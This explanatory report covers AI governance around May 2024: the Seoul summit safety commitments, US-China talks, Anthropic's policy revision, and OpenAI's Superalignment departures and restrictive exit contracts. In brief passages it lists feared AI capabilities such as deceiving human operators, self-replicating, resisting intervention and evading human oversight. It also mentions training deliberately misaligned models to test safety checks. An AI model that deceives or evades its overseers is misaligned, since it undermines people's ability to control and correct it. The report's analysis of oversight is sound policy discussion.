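# AI governance in May 2024: the Seoul summit, the OpenAI safety departures and the Colorado AI Act

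## How AI was governed at the start of May 2024

AI governance is the set of laws, agreements and company rules that limit how people build and use artificial intelligence. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva, and sixteen companies signed safety promises at a summit in Seoul. Two leaders of safety research left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Four U.S. senators published a plan for AI legislation, and Colorado's governor signed a law on the use of AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions. These events all concern how people outside an AI company can hold it to a standard of safety or fairness.

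At the start of May 2024, the mostly American developers of the most capable models faced few binding rules written for AI. They had written or voluntarily agreed to most of the limits they worked under.

### Two kinds of worry

The Geneva talks, the Seoul summit and the departures from OpenAI mainly concerned severe risks from frontier AI. Frontier AI is general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, so a model at the frontier in 2024 is well behind it now. Governments adopted a similar definition in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. One fear is that a model could help someone make a weapon or mount a cyberattack. Another is that people could lose control of the model. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*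 (2023), UK government officials listed abilities that might lead to such a loss of control, such as deceiving human operators, replicating without human help and adapting to attempts to intervene. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, conceded in the foreword that some of the risks under discussion were contentious.

Colorado's law addressed a different concern, that systems already in use could make unfair decisions about individuals. An employer may use software to rank job applicants, and a bank may use it to score people who want a loan. Such software can harm individual applicants even if it isn't advanced.

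These worries require different kinds of evidence. An applicant rejected by hiring software can complain, and a court can compare how the software treats different groups. Whether a model can help build a weapon has to be tested before anyone uses it to do so, and outsiders can run the most useful tests only if the developer lets them in. That is why access to unreleased models comes up often in arguments about frontier AI but hardly ever in arguments about hiring software.

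In 2023 governments still tended to address everyday harms such as bias together with the dangers of frontier AI. The Bletchley signatories discussed AI in housing, employment, health and justice before they turned to frontier models, and the UK planned to test models for bias as well as for dangerous capabilities. The UK has since separated the two. When ministers relaunched its testing body in February 2025, they announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

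### American promises and a presidential order

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a White House fact sheet, lists eight promises they made. The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share information on risks with one another and with governments. They would guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and help outsiders report vulnerabilities. They would develop watermarks or similar signs for AI-generated content and report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. They would also prioritize research on harms such as bias and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

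The companies promised testing without saying what result would stop a release, and the fact sheet provides for no inspector or penalty. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Washington think tank welcomed the commitments as a first step but wanted binding regulation to follow.

Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, had more force. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where Congress has already given the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Under that Act, developers had to share safety test results with the government before releasing a system, according to CDO Magazine's *Trump Revokes Biden AI Executive Order* (2025). The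 order also directed agencies to study the risks of AI and included protections for workers and consumers.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By then, agencies had finished much of the work Biden had assigned them, according to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*. But the duty on developers depended on the order and ended with it.

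### The Bletchley summit and the first AI safety institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, the UK opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. About 150 people came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, to develop policies suited to their own legal systems, and to meet again in 2024. The Seoul summit was that meeting. The declaration was non-binding, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted, and its signatories promised to act only "as appropriate".

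On the second day, a smaller group of countries and the leading developers agreed on a plan for governments to test new models before release. Participating companies said they would support independent testing of the next iteration of their models. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also records ideas that the participants left for later meetings. Several people wanted to put the existing voluntary commitments on a legal footing. Someone proposed that governments presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, at least if it was above a certain level of capability. Another suggestion was for governments to test models early in training.

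The more modest plan ran into trouble within six months. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to testing before release had not yet given the UK the access they had promised, as Computer Weekly recounted the following month. On 1 May, this was the most direct evidence of how a voluntary promise fared when a government tried to rely on it.

The UK's AI Safety Institute was waiting for that access. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The UK launched its own during the summit, and the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described it as the world's first. It employed researchers but had no power to compel anyone. Ministers stated that it was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release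 one. They hoped it would give early warning of the worst risks and let governments make better-informed decisions.

The United States set up a counterpart inside NIST following Biden's order (NIST, 2024). The British institute became the AI Security Institute when it was relaunched in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick promised that it would be "pro-innovation". It has since been renamed again but still has the task of making voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the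 US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of the British institute's.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union had almost finished a general law on AI. The European Parliament had adopted the AI Act on 13 March 2024, but on 1 May the Act still needed approval from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. The Council approved it on 21 May, the day the Seoul summit opened, and described it in its announcement, *AI Act* (2024), as the first law of its kind in the world.

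The Act sets stricter rules for systems that could do more harm, and it addresses both worries described above. It imposes duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many that employers, schools and lenders use to assess people. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra obligations for the largest.

Sidley's *One Step Closer* (2024) described transition periods of 6 to 36 months for the rules that the Council approved in May 2024. An amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported. It delayed the high-risk duties for uses such as employment, education and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged.

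### The companies' own policies

Developers had also begun to write rules for themselves. A safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its frontier models. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Both set out dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards the company would need if a model had them. Ministers reported to the UK Parliament that the British government had pressed the leading developers to publish their safety policies before Bletchley. The seven companies from the White House event had done so by 27 October 2023.

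A company that writes its own framework also decides whether it has complied, and it can change the text, so much depends on who inside the company can object. OpenAI was unusual in that a nonprofit board controlled its commercial business, and the board's duty to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity came before any duty to investors. In November 2023 the board, whose members included chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

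### Four instruments

The events of May 2024 involved four kinds of instrument for restraining AI developers. They differ in who makes the commitment, who can check it and the consequences of a breach. An executive order such as Biden's is a fifth kind, but the month's events included no new one.

| Instrument | Who makes the promise | Who can check it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks between states | Governments, to one another | The other governments, with whatever information they can get | Protest, or an end to the talks |
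| Voluntary commitments | A company, to a government or the public | Anyone, but mostly from what the company discloses | Bad publicity; no legal penalty for the breach itself |
| A company's internal promises and contracts | A company to its staff, or staff to the company | The people involved, and a court if there is a contract | For a promise, complaint or resignation; for a contract, a lawsuit or the loss of whatever it puts at stake |
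| Statutes | Nobody: a legislature imposes the duty | A regulator or attorney general with legal powers | Investigation, a court order or a fine |

States can bind themselves more tightly than the table suggests by signing a treaty. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU leaders give final go-ahead for AI act* (2024) called it the first binding international treaty on the subject. Governments chose a declaration instead at Bletchley, and again in Seoul.

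A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no court or regulator can enforce directly. A consumer protection agency may still pursue the company for misleading its customers, but it would have to prove deception rather than show that a model was unsafe. Voluntary commitments can reach further than any national legislature. In their defence, the law firm Freshfields pointed out in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that they have long been a tool of governance, particularly for new technology, and that companies based in several parts of the world can sign the same text.

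The US government still prefers voluntary commitments. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and ABC News reported that two months later the administration had not said how it would monitor them. The White House had also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but by 10 September it had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check companies against it.

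Internal promises are even harder to check from outside, since the public may never learn of them. Employees usually know when a company has broken one, but they may have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI's exit contracts became a scandal in May 2024 because such agreements can silence the people best placed to report a broken safety promise.

A statute is the only one of the four that binds a developer without its consent. Its weakness is that a legislature can change its mind before the duties begin, as the EU did in part with its high-risk rules and Colorado did completely when it repealed its 2024 law.

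### The month's events

- **14 May:** American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI.
- **From 14 May:** Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling AI much smarter than people, leave the company.
- **15 May:** Four US senators publish a roadmap for AI policy.
- **17 May:** Governor Jared Polis signs Colorado's AI law, SB 24-205.
- **21–22 May:** South Korea and the UK host the AI Seoul Summit.
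- **28 May:** OpenAI's board announces a new Safety and Security Committee.

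## Agreements without legal force: the Geneva talks and the Seoul summit

### The Geneva talks

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

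Each government published its own account. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) described a "candid and constructive" discussion in which the United States raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". According to a translation in the newsletter Geopolitechs, the Chinese foreign ministry wanted the United Nations to lead global governance of AI and objected to American restrictions on China in the field.

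The Geneva talks produced no joint text, and the Americans had not wanted one. US officials told reporters beforehand that they sought only an exchange of views and would not negotiate over their technology protection policies (Breaking Defense, *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'*, 2024). In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blamed the lack of progress on mismatched delegations. They wrote that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political officials, so the talks drifted into politics and trade. The attendance lists only partly support this explanation, since China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator also took part.

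Later contacts produced statements of principle and plans for more talks. In 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, neither made his restraint conditional on the other's. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold a new dialogue on AI. Officials held a first session during trade talks that September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported, the two governments announced a standing dialogue, with its next meeting due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

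Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent did not mention any way for either country to check that the other was complying.

### What governments agreed in Seoul

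A week after the Geneva talks, governments at the Seoul summit issued three texts. On 21 May, leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, which set safety, innovation and inclusion as the goals of AI governance. They attached a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, mainly through their AI safety institutes. China did not join either of these two texts.

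On 22 May ministers from a larger group, 27 countries and the EU, signed a statement on severe risks. They agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk beyond which a model is intolerable unless its developer reduces the risk. The ministers' two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks were evading human oversight and giving meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons.

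Chinese officials joined the ministers' discussions in Seoul, but the UK government's list of signatories does not include China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. The Seoul statement was more specific about dangerous capabilities than the declaration, but it lacked China, the only Bletchley signatory besides the United States that was home to several leading developers.

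The ministers planned to draw up proposals for shared thresholds with companies, academics and civil society before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Such thresholds would have given outsiders a standard that the companies had not written for themselves. The closing statement in Paris contained no thresholds, and the United States and the UK declined to sign it.

In November 2024, governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share research and develop good practice for testing advanced models. China was not an initial member, which MacCarthy and Schonander regretted.

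Governments in Seoul could also draw on the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which an international group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had published a few days before the summit. The experts disagreed about how quickly capabilities would grow and how likely people were to lose control of AI. The ministers resolved to support further editions. A shared account of the evidence could help governments choose thresholds, but they would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

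### What sixteen companies promised

The companies made more detailed promises than the governments did. The sixteen that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Some were from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and China, whereas the seven companies that made commitments at the White House in 2023 were all American.

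Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024), each signatory had until the Paris summit to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. The companies also affirmed a list of existing good practices that matches the eight White House promises almost item for item.

The new promises fill eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three outcomes. Paragraphs I to V cover risk management, paragraph VI covers accountability inside the company, and paragraphs VII and VIII cover openness to outsiders.

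| Paragraph | What the company promises | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release | Whether assessment before and during training is "appropriate", and whether to consider outside evaluations |
| II | To set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them with examples, and monitor how close a model is | Where the thresholds lie, after taking advice from "trusted actors" |
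| III | To explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and to stop if it cannot keep the risk below that level | Whether the remaining risk is low enough |
| V | To keep improving its ability to do all this | How much to invest |
| VI | To keep to paragraphs I–V, and to assign staff and resources to the task | Who is responsible, and whether anyone independent oversees them |
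| VII | To report publicly on how it carries out the commitments, and to share further details with trusted actors such as its home government | What to withhold from the public because it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing its models, its framework and its compliance | Whether outsiders take part at all |

Paragraph VIII shows how limited the outside checks are. A company that involves nobody can comply by admitting it.

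### The promise to stop

Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise in the text. A company must have a process under which it continues to develop or deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the company's thresholds. "In the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below those thresholds.

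The promise in paragraph IV covers development as well as release, which matters because a company can lose control of a model, or have it stolen, before any customer uses it. At the end of the summit, Michelle Donelan described the commitments more narrowly, as thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models". Under her description, a company could keep training a dangerous model as long as it didn't release it, which paragraph IV forbids.

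Suppose a company has set its threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic's policy had a threshold much like this. During training, a new model starts to do well on biology tests. The company must monitor how close the model is to the threshold and assess the risk before release. It may block dangerous requests with filters and tighten security around the weights. If it then concludes that the remaining risk is below the threshold, it can release the model. If it concludes that no available safeguard would be enough, it must not release the model or develop it further.

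The company itself picks the tests, interprets the scores and decides how much protection the filters give. It does not need a second opinion or any government's approval for the release.

The Seoul text includes a note that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but Anthropic could not always do this for biology. In its announcement of version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a lengthy laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

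Anthropic applied stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution. Another company could have read the same ambiguous results as permission to go ahead, and outsiders would have struggled to prove a breach of paragraph IV.

Different companies' thresholds are also hard to compare. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a baseline without generative AI. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's. Shared government thresholds might have prevented this.

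### Who kept the promises

When the sixteen companies signed, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The others had about nine months to write a framework. Four more companies joined later, and the UK government last added names to its list on 7 February 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen. Some companies that had written no such policy before Seoul, such as Amazon and Microsoft, now had public ones that outsiders could cite against them. The commitments probably deserve some credit, although companies also had laws to prepare for by then.

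Six signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* treats two others as partial cases. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks in a framework, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The six without a framework included all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu). Two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had not signed the commitments.

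Publishing a framework was the easiest promise to check, and paragraph IV is a harder test. METR found that eight of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting development and nine included conditions for halting deployment, but only six included both.

| Conditions in the published framework, December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| For halting both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
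| For halting deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| For halting development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| For halting neither | Cohere |
| No framework for severe risks | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Fewer than a third of the signatories had put both halves of paragraph IV into a published policy. Even that count is generous, because it includes policies that contain a condition whether or not the company would act on it. Meta's wording was among the firmest. It said it would "stop development" if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. xAI, by contrast, described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

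The two governments that had announced the commitments had no agreed procedure for deciding that a company was in breach.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic is harder to judge than a company that has published nothing, because it had a detailed framework before Seoul and then weakened the part closest to paragraph IV.

Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause if a model reached dangerous capabilities before the matching safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now distinguishes between measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do and more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. It sets public safety goals and grades its own progress toward them, but does not treat them as hard commitments.

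At the same time, Anthropic also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, including any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review these reports with little or nothing redacted. Anthropic's models at the time did not yet require such a review, but the company was testing the process.

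Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change:

- **Unclear tests.** The company could not always tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case when it asked others to act.
- **Slow governments.** It had hoped that dangerous capabilities would prompt governments to require safeguards from everyone. Policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway at the federal level in the United States.
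- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. This is a serious point in its favour, because outsiders are better informed when a company openly withdraws a promise than when it keeps the wording but makes it meaningless.

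The Seoul text also gives Anthropic a defence. Because the science is still developing, the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to the three outcomes "may evolve", provided they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did at length. The promise to stop is in paragraph IV, so on a literal reading a company may revise even that. Only the broad outcomes, such as managing risks effectively, would then be fixed.

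But this reading makes paragraph IV nearly worthless, because the promise to stop applies when a company cannot make a model safe enough. Anthropic justified changing the rule by arguing that the necessary safeguards may be beyond any single company. If so, that is a reason to stop under paragraph IV. A more natural reading is that companies may revise their tests, thresholds and safeguards as they learn more, but must still stop at the threshold.

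The clause on evolving approaches refers to "the evolving state of the science". Anthropic's difficulty with biology tests fits that description well, but its complaint about the political climate does not. Neither paragraph IV nor the clause makes an exception for a company whose rivals or government have failed to act.

The practical case for such an exception is that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it, and the world may be no safer. That is also an argument for a rule that binds every developer, and all sixteen companies could have raised it before they signed a promise without that exception.

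On balance, version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, which requires a company to set out a process for stopping and to commit to using it. Anthropic would break the promise more seriously if it went on to develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, but the policy change does not show that it has done so. The change also makes METR's December 2025 count out of date, because METR examined version 2.2.

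### Which promises became law

By the time Anthropic revised its policy, legislators had made some of the Seoul commitments mandatory. Anthropic cited California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice as examples of governments starting to require frameworks for catastrophic risks, and counted this as a success for voluntary policies like its own.

California's law, passed in 2025, is the clearest case. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the text METR quotes. The framework must describe how the developer defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses whether a model has reached them. These requirements cover much of paragraphs II and VI. A developer that ignores its framework now breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can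 seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

The developer still chooses the thresholds. California requires it to follow the framework it has written, but does not order it to stop at a particular level of risk. That gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework modest. Anthropic addresses these legal requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so changing its voluntary policy does not necessarily change what a regulator can enforce. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to create and publish a framework.

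The EU code is more detailed about thresholds. Developers that sign it must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. At least one tier must be higher than the model has yet reached, as METR notes, so a developer must describe a more dangerous model in advance. The code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce.

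The code also comes closest to paragraph IV, because its signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. As under the Seoul commitments, the developer judges the risks first, but in Europe it must justify its judgment to a regulator.

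## OpenAI's safety departures and its exit contracts

On 21 May 2024, the day OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments, the Fortune editor Jeremy Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) that the company had broken a safety promise. In July 2023 it had pledged computing power to a new research group, the Superalignment team. Both of the team's leaders had resigned the week before Kahn's report. The public had also just learned that OpenAI was threatening to take shares from departing employees who refused to promise never to criticise it.

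### What the Superalignment team was for

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers align chatbots partly by having people rate answers and training the model to give the kind the raters prefer. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI thought superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade, and that people would not be able to supervise it reliably. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike gave their new team four years to solve the problem.

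The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and run it on a great many chips to do much of the remaining work. During training, other AI systems would help people judge work too hard for them to check alone. The team would then search the model for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to check whether its tests caught them.

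All this needed compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI, and OpenAI's other projects needed the same chips.

### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI announced that, over four years, it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem. "To date" limited the pledge to a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023, however much it bought afterwards, so it promised much less than a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power.

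Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by then came to 100 units a year, and its total doubled every year. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would count the 20%, and gave three possibilities. The table compares them with a fifth of the company's total compute.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's whole compute (invented figures) | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 |
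| A fifth of the whole, every year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |
| 20% of the 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 amount, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2% of the 2023 amount for three years, the rest in the fourth | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

Under the most generous reading of the pledge, alignment research gets 80 of the 1,500 units, or about 5%. Under the other two readings, it gets just over 1%. The last schedule would also let OpenAI give the team almost nothing at first without breaking the pledge.

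The pledge was also loose about which teams would use the compute. OpenAI dedicated it to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and described the Superalignment team as its main bet among many teams that would contribute. It could therefore have counted compute used for alignment work elsewhere in the company towards the 20%.

### Two resignations

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024. Leike followed the same day with a two-word post, "I resigned", as Fortune (2024) reported.

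Sutskever did not criticise the company. He wrote that he was confident it would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was "both safe and beneficial". AGI usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever had played no part in running the team since voting to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Leike had in effect led it alone for six months.

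On 17 May Leike explained his decision in a series of posts. He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that over the years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wanted much more work on security, monitoring, alignment and the effects of AI on society. His complaint therefore covered the next few models as well as a superintelligence that might be years away.

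OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied on 18 May. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces their statement in full. They pointed to their work on making GPT-4 safe to release and to the company's Preparedness Framework. They accepted that future models would need more safety work, which might delay releases. They argued that nobody had a proven method for reaching AGI safely, so the company had to learn from close testing of real systems. They did not mention the 20% pledge or Leike's complaint about compute.

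Kahn's report came out three days later. Six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told him that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Teams could ask for extra chips between quarterly budgets, but senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Five sources said the shortage got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, when the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the team had been short from the start, which would mean that the fight over Altman doesn't fully explain the shortage.

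The anonymous sources agreed on the main point, and Leike had said much the same under his own name. They had lost a budget fight, though, so they were probably not neutral. OpenAI could have argued that most of the compute was due later, since the four years run until July 2027, but it did not answer Kahn's request for comment.

### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

On 17 May, Vox published Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), which revealed why so few former employees had spoken about the company. Her second Vox report, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, and she published the most important ones.

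The contracts depended on how OpenAI paid its staff. Employees often received most of their pay as equity, a share in the company's value. Equity vests over time, and employees normally regard vested equity as pay they have already earned. Investors valued OpenAI at $86 billion in early 2024, so a long-serving researcher could have vested equity worth millions of dollars.

A departing employee went through roughly these steps:

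1. **The release.** OpenAI sent a general release, a contract in which the leaver gives up legal claims against the company. The covering letter warned that anyone with vested equity had to sign within 60 days to keep it.
2. **The deadline.** In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after only seven days. One employee asked for another week and got a refusal. When a different employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".
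3. **The promise of silence.** The papers included a non-disparagement agreement that lasted for life. They also forbade the signer to reveal that the agreement existed.
4. **The penalty.** A leaver who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticised OpenAI, could lose all of their vested equity.

Companies often pay departing staff extra in return for a promise like this, but OpenAI offered only what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

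OpenAI could also put pressure on departing employees by excluding them from share sales. Its shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees can usually sell only when the company organises a sale, known as a tender offer. When one departing employee refused to sign the first set of papers and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent new ones. It no longer threatened to cancel his equity, but warned that he could not take part in future sales unless he signed, which meant he might never be able to sell his shares.

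### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He expected to lose his equity, which he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth, unless he signed an exit agreement. The agreement would bar him from ever explaining publicly why he had left, or even saying that a contract prevented him.

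He refused to sign, so he could say what he thought of the company's leaders, though the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing its secrets. His refusal also gave Piper a named person who could describe the choice. Those who had signed could not safely do so, which is largely why the arrangement had stayed hidden.

### What the executives knew

After Piper's first report, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Altman apologised on 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

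The leaked documents make this hard to accept without more explanation. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, signed the covering letter with the 60-day warning, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the non-disparagement agreement. On 10 April 2023, Altman signed the founding papers of the company that holds employees' equity. Under those papers, employees who leave lose their equity if they do not sign a release within 60 days. The papers also let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and decide who may sell shares.

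Altman may have signed the documents without reading the clauses, because chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have prepared. But these clauses were unusual, and they concerned most of what his employees earned. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. OpenAI was still pressing departing employees to sign quickly that spring.

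In an April 2025 declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Todor Markov, a former researcher at the company, went further and accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he had known. This is one former employee's judgment, but a false statement in a court filing can have legal consequences.

### The release of former staff

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most of those who had already agreed to it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). By this account, Kokotajlo had not lost his equity.

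The release did not cover people whose agreements were mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated such terms. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out how few former employees had publicly confirmed they were free to speak.

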